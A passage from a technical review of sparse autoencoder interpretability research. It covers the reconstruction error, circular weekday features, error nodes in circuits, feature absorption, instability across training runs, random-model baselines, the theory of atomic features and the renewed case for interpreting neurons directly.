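They tested this division on artificial activations for which they knew the answer. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as activations, hid some of the features, and added known amounts of noise to represent the dense component and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error. However, the method didn't work properly on sums of random directions, even without noise. The division is therefore reliable only if a model's true features resemble the ones its autoencoder has learned, and nobody can check that resemblance directly.

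Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary in which the two parts were about the same size. The new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59% for the nonlinear part. Features from the linear part were also about five percentage points easier to describe. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The autoencoder that explains 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error has clearly found structure there, but introduced error could also have such structure, because it is a sum over the few features active on each token.

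The nonlinear error also affects predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the nonlinear error or the rest of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added. So even if the autoencoder introduces the nonlinear error, that error disrupts the model about as much as an equal amount of the remaining error.

If a weak encoder causes the nonlinear error, a better search for feature strengths should reduce it. Engels and colleagues tested this with gradient pursuit, keeping the same dictionaries and the same number of active features on each token. It reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They suspect that the search mainly fixes simple problems such as shrinkage. Alternatively, the decoder directions may be slightly wrong, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues found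 on artificial data. In that case, no search over strengths could remove the error. Either way, the result weakens the case that the one-step encoder is the main problem.

Information from earlier in the model helped a little more. Autoencoder reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the latest attention and MLP outputs each predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error.

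### Circles and curved surfaces

Another candidate for the dense component is a concept that needs more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines such a concept as one that can't be split into simpler parts, even after rotating the space. Latitude and longitude don't qualify if they vary independently, because each could have its own direction. Dog breeds also don't qualify if each breed has its own direction and only one is present at a time.

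To find concepts that qualify, they grouped decoder directions with high cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shape of the results. In GPT-2 Small, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B had similar circles for days and months. They also edited activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and showed that these models use the circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward a number of days.

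A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle in two ways. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point exactly, but most points need two of them to be active. With only one active feature per point, the dictionary has to place many directions around the circle and use the nearest. If a point is at an angle $\theta$ from the nearest direction, the best single-feature reconstruction leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ times the circle's squared radius. For points spread evenly around the circle, the average error is:

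| Directions around the circle | Squared error, as a share of the squared radius |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 0.4% |

Training rewards sparsity, so Engels and colleagues expect the dictionary to use many directions for a concept represented on a circle. This uses up features and still leaves some error. It also splits the concept among many features, and the list of their activations doesn't show that they are neighbours on the circle.

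Adding features reduces the error much more slowly on surfaces that curve in more dimensions. On a circle, each doubling of the number of features cuts the squared error to about a quarter. On a surface that curves in $d$ independent directions, the squared error falls roughly as the number of features to the power $-2/d$, so with $d = 10$, doubling the number of features removes only about 13% of it. This is only a rough guide, because real autoencoders can combine several features at once, but it shows how a wide dictionary could improve very slowly even when there is no noise.

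#### Is the weekday circle really a circle?

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the points between the days on the circle. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, moving the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 and measuring what changed later in the model. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like the spokes of a wheel.

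If the circle were continuous, it might also represent time of day, with late Monday falling between Monday and Tuesday. The earlier work had found hints of this. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", Gupta and colleagues found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts to clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, although moving it in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours.

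Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations along the spokes and didn't fill the gaps either. The activations also formed seven clusters in ordinary web text. Changing the context shifted all seven clusters together without rotating them around the circle.

These results make weekdays a much easier case for a sparse autoencoder. A spoke is a fixed direction with a variable strength, which is what a single feature represents. Seven features with one active at a time could therefore cover most of what the model does with weekdays. The circular order still matters for calendar arithmetic, and other concepts may vary continuously, but a circular plot alone doesn't show that the error contains the missing parts of a circle.

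#### Curvature across layers

Evidence about activations as a whole comes from *The Geometric Wall*, in which Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared each layer's results with estimates of the shape of its activations: how many dimensions they vary in locally and how strongly they curve.

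A few active features can span only a flat piece of space, so they can't fit a curved surface exactly. If the flat piece touches the surface at one point, the gap between them grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point. A dictionary can cover the surface with more and smaller flat pieces, but this requires many more features.

In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly the error fell with width. Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so this could have been a side effect of depth. To test this, Zaher and colleagues left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted their rates from the remaining layers. Curvature and dimension together still predicted 83% and 96% of the variation in the two models, better than any formula based on depth.

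They could estimate a floor at only six layers, three in each model, because the other layers didn't have enough different widths. Within each model, layers with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. With three layers per model, the order would match by chance one time in six, so the match is weak support. The released autoencoders also had different amounts of training at different widths, which affects the estimated rates.

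Zaher and colleagues provide clearer evidence from a controlled experiment. They built 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently, and trained TopK autoencoders of five widths on each. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, while curvature explained 9%. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51% of the variation and dimension explained 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly. Curvature can therefore produce an apparent error floor, though the experiment doesn't show how much of a real model's floor comes from it.

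### Error nodes in circuits

The evidence so far concerns what the error looks like. To find out whether the model uses the error, researchers can include it in a diagram of the model's computation. Marks and colleagues build such diagrams, called sparse feature circuits, for specific tasks. Each node is either one feature or one whole error term, at a particular layer and token, and the connections show which nodes influence which others.

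They find the important nodes by comparing pairs of inputs. For example, "The teacher" should lead to "is" and "The teachers" to "are". Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model processes the first input but the node takes its value from the second:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

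Running the model once for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients and keep the nodes above a threshold. To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

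On subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 feature and error nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and one of about 500 accounted for most of Gemma 2 2B's. Circuits made from individual neurons needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B to account for half. The comparison favours features partly because each error node counts as only one node. A feature node is a single number, but an error node in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream is a vector of 2,304 numbers, which can carry far more information.

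Marks and colleagues therefore also tested the circuits without error nodes and found that the model depends heavily on the residual stream's errors. But the error nodes weren't enough by themselves, since removing just a few important features eliminated the model's ability to do the task even with every error node left in place.

For a sentence that begins "The girls that the teacher sees", the diagrams show a plausible method. Some features detect whether the main noun is singular or plural, others detect the end of the clause between the noun and its verb, and the model then uses the noun's number to choose the verb. But the circuits small enough for people to examine had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they leave out most of what the model does.

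### Steps spread across layers?

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, looked more closely at the error nodes in Gemma 2 2B. It used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". The team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model clearly preferred the right verb. On the others, the denominator of the faithfulness score was often close to zero, which produced extreme values. Filtering the prompts lowered the score of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53.

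The team then replaced the residual stream's error terms on the last token with their averages at every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13 even though all the features stayed in the computation, so the model had almost lost the ability to choose the right verb. No single layer caused the drop. Replacing the errors over a short run of early or middle layers left faithfulness above 0.7, while replacing them at layers 11 to 18 reduced it to about 0.3.

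Next, the team kept the errors at their averages but restored some features to their values in an undisturbed run. Restoring about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.8. One of the main features there represents a plural subject. The errors in earlier layers therefore seemed to matter largely because the model used them to compute these later features.

The team's preferred explanation is cross-layer superposition, an idea from Anthropic. A model may compute a concept gradually, with several layers each adding part of it to the residual stream. An autoencoder at one layer might recognise the concept only once it is complete, leaving the unfinished versions in the error. The team first hypothesised that the errors were building up a single plural-subject feature, but weakened that claim when restoring the feature alone wasn't enough.

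A simpler explanation is that replacing the errors at 24 layers gives the later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and this alone may stop them from computing the plural features. Restoring those features by hand would repair the damage in this case too, so the restoration experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

But unfamiliar input can't explain everything. When the team took error terms from a sentence whose subject differed in grammatical number and inserted them into the original, the model moved towards the other verb form, so the errors must contain information about the subject. This doesn't show that they are intermediate steps, because if the encoder underestimates a plural feature that is already in the dictionary, the rest of the plural signal goes into the error and is inserted along with it. Removing the linear and nonlinear parts of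 the error separately would be a useful test, because unlearned features and unfinished concepts should be mainly in the linear part.

The team also tried to test its explanation with crosscoders. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reads activations from several layers and reconstructs them all from a single list of features, so it could in principle recognise a concept before the concept is complete. Too many features died during training for the results to be useful, so cross-layer superposition remains a possible explanation that has not been tested directly.

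Another experiment from the project shows that the method used to train classifiers can make the error seem more informative than it is. At first, simple classifiers trained on the error detected various facts about a text more accurately than classifiers trained on the full activation, even though the full activation contains everything the encoder had to work with. When the team switched to a better training method, the classifiers trained on the full activation did best.

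### Attempts to model the error

If part of the error is dense but linear, an autoencoder could have a side channel for it, a small set of directions that are always available and don't count towards sparsity. Engels and colleagues suggest this as a future design. Delisle and Tan's separate treatment of the dominant direction is a one-dimensional version. A side channel would improve the reconstruction, but whatever passed through it would remain unexplained.

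In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tries to model the error from the features. Claflin's idea is that an activation represents both which concepts are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" has different implications next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis", and a plain sum of features can't represent that difference without a separate feature for each combination.

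Claflin predicts the error with a linear part, $\sum_i w_i f_i + b$, and a nonlinear part based on products of feature activations:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2\Big] = \sum_{i<j} v_i v_j\, f_i f_j$$

Each feature has a learned list of 300 numbers, $v_i$, and the formula applies to each position in the list separately. A pair of features contributes only when both are active. Without these lists, the model would have to learn a separate weight for every pair, which is more than a billion weights for a dictionary of 50,000 features.

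Claflin tested this on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. Adding the two parts to an autoencoder that had already finished training reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, and the linear part accounted for about 95% of the correction. Training everything together reduced the error by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. It also brought the model's predictions closer to the originals:

| Part added in joint training | Reduction in KL divergence | Improvement in cross-entropy loss |
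|---|---|---|
| Linear only | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Nonlinear only | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

The nonlinear part had only 3% of the parameters but achieved about 16.5% of the total improvement when used alone. Claflin notes that most of this improvement overlaps with the linear part's. Adding the nonlinear part to the linear one increased the reduction in KL divergence by only one percentage point. This gives little support to the idea that much of the error consists of nonlinear combinations of features.

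The large linear gain is also hard to interpret, because a decoder is already a weighted sum of feature activations. Adding another weighted sum only changes the directions:

$$\sum_i f_i\, d_i + \sum_i f_i\, w_i = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i + w_i)$$

If both sums use the same active features, a well-trained decoder should leave almost nothing for the linear part to correct. The gain suggests that the original decoder was far from the best one for those features, or that the linear part could use features the decoder couldn't. In the first experiment, some of the 23% improvement may come from adapting the decoder to fewer features. The autoencoder's error was 0.136 after its own training but 0.367 in the comparison, which kept only the 250 strongest features on each token.

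Claflin also looked for meaning in the nonlinear part by training a second autoencoder on it. Clamping one of its features changed the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that depended on the combination of the two ($p = 0.027$). Claflin had selected this feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to these properties, so the result needs repeating on features chosen in advance. The usual method of labelling features by the passages that activate them most strongly didn't work here, because those passages mostly suggested words like "that" and punctuation.

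## Are the features the model's own variables or products of the autoencoder?

An autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly using features that are not the model's own variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Suppose a model represents a blue square by adding a "blue" direction and a "square" direction. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, reconstructs any coloured shape exactly with two active features. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, does so with only one. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

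Tests on artificial data, where the true directions are known, show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding those directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained roughly two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions. The BatchTopK autoencoder closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of the 3,200.

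In a more realistic version, a few directions were common and most were rare. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

This test was hard because the number of active directions was a fifth of the number of dimensions. In one of the team's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, 160 features were active in 2,304 dimensions, or 7%, so real activations may be easier to decompose. But with a real model, we would see only the 71% and couldn't tell which of the four results we had.

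### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary can replace one feature with several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for stretches that encode readable text.

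Feature splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to describe, and whether we want one feature or two depends on the task.

Absorption does more damage. A general feature stays silent in some cases that it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken over its part of the activation. Suppose the model has a direction $s$ for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction $t$ for the word "short", both of length 1. Its activation is $s$ on "snake" (ignoring everything else about snakes) and $s + t$ on "short". Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words exactly:

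| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of feature 1 | $s$ | $s$ |
| Decoder direction of feature 2 | $t$ | $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Active on "snake" | Feature 1, at 1 | Feature 1, at 1 |
| Active on "short" | Both, at 1 | Feature 2, at 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Absorption lowers the penalty without adding error, so training favours it. A one-step encoder can also implement it. Feature 1 can use the encoder direction $s - t$, whose dot product with the activation is 1 on "snake" and 0 on "short". Feature 2 can use $\sqrt{2}\,t$, which gives 0 on "snake" and 1.41 on "short".

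Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept occurs only together with another. They also trained a small autoencoder on four artificial concepts. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by asking the model for the first letters of words and training a linear classifier to detect each letter from the residual stream. At layer 3, in a public dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word such as "SHORT", was active there instead.

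Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activated about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 normally did, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Setting feature 1085 to zero harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's decoder direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

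Someone who switched off feature 6510 to remove "starts with S" would therefore leave the concept intact on "short". The error term doesn't reliably reveal this problem either, because absorption can occur without any error. In this case the autoencoder's units clearly differ from the model's. The model represents the initial S with a single direction across many words, and the sparsity penalty is what keeps the feature from activating on "short".

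Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect. They also couldn't measure absorption after layer 17, because attention has by then copied the letter to the token where the model gives its answer. Matryoshka training aims to reduce absorption, but the incentive remains whenever an autoencoder is trained to be sparse and some concepts imply others.

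### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues used stitching to find out what a larger autoencoder adds. They inserted a feature from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the change in squared error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rose, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and adding the feature counted it twice.

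One study trained eight autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features. Adding a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one usually reduced the smaller one's reconstruction error if the feature's cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest features in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. Where this feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose from 2.23 to 2.52.

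The remaining features overlapped with ones in the smaller dictionary, but not all of them came from splitting a single feature. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's features, which suggested that the larger dictionary combined concepts, as in the example with colours and shapes.

To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a larger one. The smaller autoencoder used about four of its features to reconstruct each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled features that an ordinary autoencoder of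 similar size had learned from the activations.

The results show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but they are less conclusive about whether the features of large dictionaries are mere combinations. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the remaining variance could be specific to Einstein. A model could have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to its directions for scientists and Germany because the ideas are related. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible whether or not the features are combinations.

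### Two runs on the same data

Changing an autoencoder's starting weights is enough to change the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

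Autoencoders trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features across training runs. On an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features, the figure was 42%. Training more autoencoders reduced the unshared fraction only slowly. With nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in no other run.

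Features that appeared in only one run were harder to describe on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. A single run therefore misses many interpretable features that another run would find.

Autoencoders trained from different starting weights shared fewer features when the dictionary was wider or more features were active, and shared more when training was longer. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose explain why the features differ between runs by noting that the loss has many local minima, and the starting weights affect which one training settles in.

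The 30% figure is for an MLP layer. Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared fewer features in the residual stream than in the MLPs for GPT-2 and SmolLM, but more for Pythia. Delisle and Tan reported higher rates for the residual stream, 44% to 68%, but they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the subspaces spanned by groups of features largely recur even where the individual features don't. Two runs may therefore capture much the same information but divide it into different features.

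Even 30% is far more than chance would produce. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so essentially none would reach 0.7. Something in the activations must determine the shared features. But 30% is also low enough to be strong evidence against treating any one dictionary as the list of the model's concepts, though part of each dictionary could still be such a list.

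### Random models and random dictionaries

If readable features show what a model has learned, an untrained model shouldn't have them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK autoencoders on the activations. In other versions, they kept the trained embeddings or used the weights saved before training.

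A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a set of passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

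The control suggests that random models do so well because a random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for that word, and a description such as "the word 'bank'" will accurately predict when the feature activates. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. Features from random models concentrated on one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas.

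A high description score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. But a feature that responds to the same idea in several languages, or to both a bug and its consequences, would be hard to explain by repeated tokens alone.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They trained three restricted versions of an autoencoder with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B. One had fixed random decoder directions and another fixed random encoder directions. The third, the soft-frozen version, could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

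The soft-frozen version nearly matched normal training. With 160 active features and the JumpReLU design, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal training. With BatchTopK, its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also matched or beat normal training on a test of targeted editing. This test copies features from one city to another to change, for example, the country the model places Paris in without changing the language it says people speak there.

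However, the soft-frozen autoencoder is much less random than it sounds and could have learned a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with the concept, which is not far below the 0.7 that counts as a match between two training runs.

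The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they did noticeably worse on two measures. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. On targeted editing, the fixed decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 and the fixed encoder 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. Learning the directions therefore improves both explained variance and targeted editing.

To test concept detection, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single best feature for recognising, say, a profession or a programming language. With about 225 active features, autoencoders with a fixed random decoder scored 0.70, the same as normally trained ones, and those with a fixed random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by luck, so finding one that detects a concept is weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated that concept. The researchers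 present their results as a criticism of these tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders in general.

### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that this instability is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, called atoms. The paper assumes a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly $Az$. The columns of $A$ are the $M$ atomic directions, and $z$ is a list of non-negative strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. The paper also assumes that the directions in any small group differ enough for $z$ to be recovered from the activation.

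By their first theorem, the atomic dictionary is essentially unique if the atoms occur in every combination of $K$, with sufficiently varied strengths. No other exact dictionary can work with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features would need at least $2K$ active on some inputs.

The theorem's assumption about combinations fails in the example with colours and shapes, because no shape is both red and blue and so not every pair of atoms occurs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the nine combined features, which represent each shape with one active feature instead of the two that the six true features need. Language also has many alternatives that exclude each other, such as singular and plural, so a real model may not satisfy the assumption.

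#### Recovering the most common atoms

Real dictionaries are too small and leave some error. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ will contain a close match for atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and more atoms pass the test, starting with the most common.

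Peng and colleagues give an intuition for why a small dictionary wouldn't fill up with combinations instead. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word that cancels the pavement, so separate words would have been better. The argument works only if the two things sometimes occur apart, which the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder uses the right sparsity and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible.

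The guarantee is weak. If the probability of the $i$-th most common atom falls in proportion to $1/i^2$, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. The autoencoders did much better than the guarantee in the team's simulations. Korznikov and colleagues' results on realistic artificial data also fit the principle, since nearly all the directions their autoencoders found were common ones.

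A third theorem extends the result to concepts that imply other concepts, as "dog" implies "pet". A large enough dictionary should have one feature that is active on all pets and a separate feature for each kind of pet. This contradicts the usual view that general features disappear permanently as dictionaries grow.

#### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with TopK autoencoders of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 90 million texts. The activations came from two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector.

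The first prediction was that many features in a small dictionary would reappear in every larger one. Of the 4,096 features in one of the smaller dictionaries, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger dictionaries. More common features were more likely to reappear, as the theory predicts.

The second was that dictionaries trained on different texts would share features. Between pairs of dictionaries trained on five different collections, 26% to 59% of features matched. One collection contained only datasets built from Wikipedia, and another contained none of them. Directions from principal component analysis, an older statistical method, matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%. The overlap between dictionaries is substantial, but beating principal component analysis is a modest achievement because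 that method is known to depend heavily on the data.

The third was that general features would return in large dictionaries after disappearing from medium-sized ones. The clearest example was a feature in the Gemini model for inputs that start with "a". For certain two-letter beginnings, the table shows the share of inputs on which the most general "a" feature was active.

| Features in dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
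|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

According to Peng and colleagues, the smallest dictionary has room for only one feature for the whole family. The medium one has room for a few, and it needs fewer active features because its "ab", "ap" and "as" features each combine the general "a" direction with something specific. Peng and colleagues call these combined features molecules, and the arrangement is the same as in absorption. The largest dictionary has room for separate general and specific features.

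Leask and colleagues argue that large dictionaries combine the features of small ones, while Peng and colleagues argue that small dictionaries contain combinations that large ones separate. The number of active features may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 in their smallest dictionaries to 128 in their largest. When they gave the smaller dictionaries 128 as well, the dip in the "a" feature disappeared. Leask and colleagues' autoencoders had between 35 and 44 active features at every size from 768 to 98,304, so the atomic theory would predict combinations in the larger ones.

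This makes it plausible that strict sparsity causes much of the splitting and absorption. It also conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' view that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity is unlikely to be enough to prevent absorption. They tested dictionaries with up to about 65,000 features and found absorption at every sparsity they tried, although it was less common when more features were active.

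#### What the tests leave open

None of these tests used a residual stream. An embedding model is trained to summarise a text in a single vector, while a language model's residual stream has a vector for each token at each layer and holds unfinished computations as well as results. The stream also has massive activations, which strongly affect what a TopK autoencoder learns. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream a natural next step.

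A feature that persists across dictionaries may also come from the text more than from the model. Heap and colleagues found many single-token features in random transformers, and such features might persist in larger dictionaries and across datasets just as well. Repeating the three tests on a random model would show how much of the stability comes from training. Peng and colleagues compared their two embedding models and found that about 11,000 of the 131,072 features, or 8%, had closely correlated activations. They suggest that both models use some of the same atoms, but two models given similar text could also share features for common words and topics.

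The theory also doesn't identify which features in a given dictionary are atoms. About 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries didn't persist, and these are molecules under the theory. Anyone who wants features that don't depend on one particular autoencoder could reasonably keep only those that persist across several sizes and training runs.

### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a 14-point interpretability scale, and the median neuron scored zero. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now argues in two publications that this starting point was misleading.

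*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, revisits InceptionV1, an image model that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. When Cammarata trained smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind, but didn't combine unrelated things. Superposition would predict such combinations when space is short.

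Cammarata gives rough figures from a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take large positive or negative values, and the check treats the two sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the check includes. One neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later also to "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as the neuron's job expanding step by step, but a stricter judge might call the neuron polysemantic.

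*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and another model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active on a passage. The judgments were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easier test than using a closely related passage. Replacing a neuron's real activations with predicted ones, where the real ones were strong, undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

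Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their descriptions of neurons are also most precise for strong activations, as with autoencoder features. However, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still treats widespread polysemanticity as a fundamental obstacle to interpreting neurons.

Neurons have a clear advantage over features because they are known to be part of the model. They are the same for everyone who studies it and don't depend on an autoencoder's dictionary size, sparsity penalty or random starting weights, though people can still describe a neuron wrongly.

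#### What this means for the residual stream

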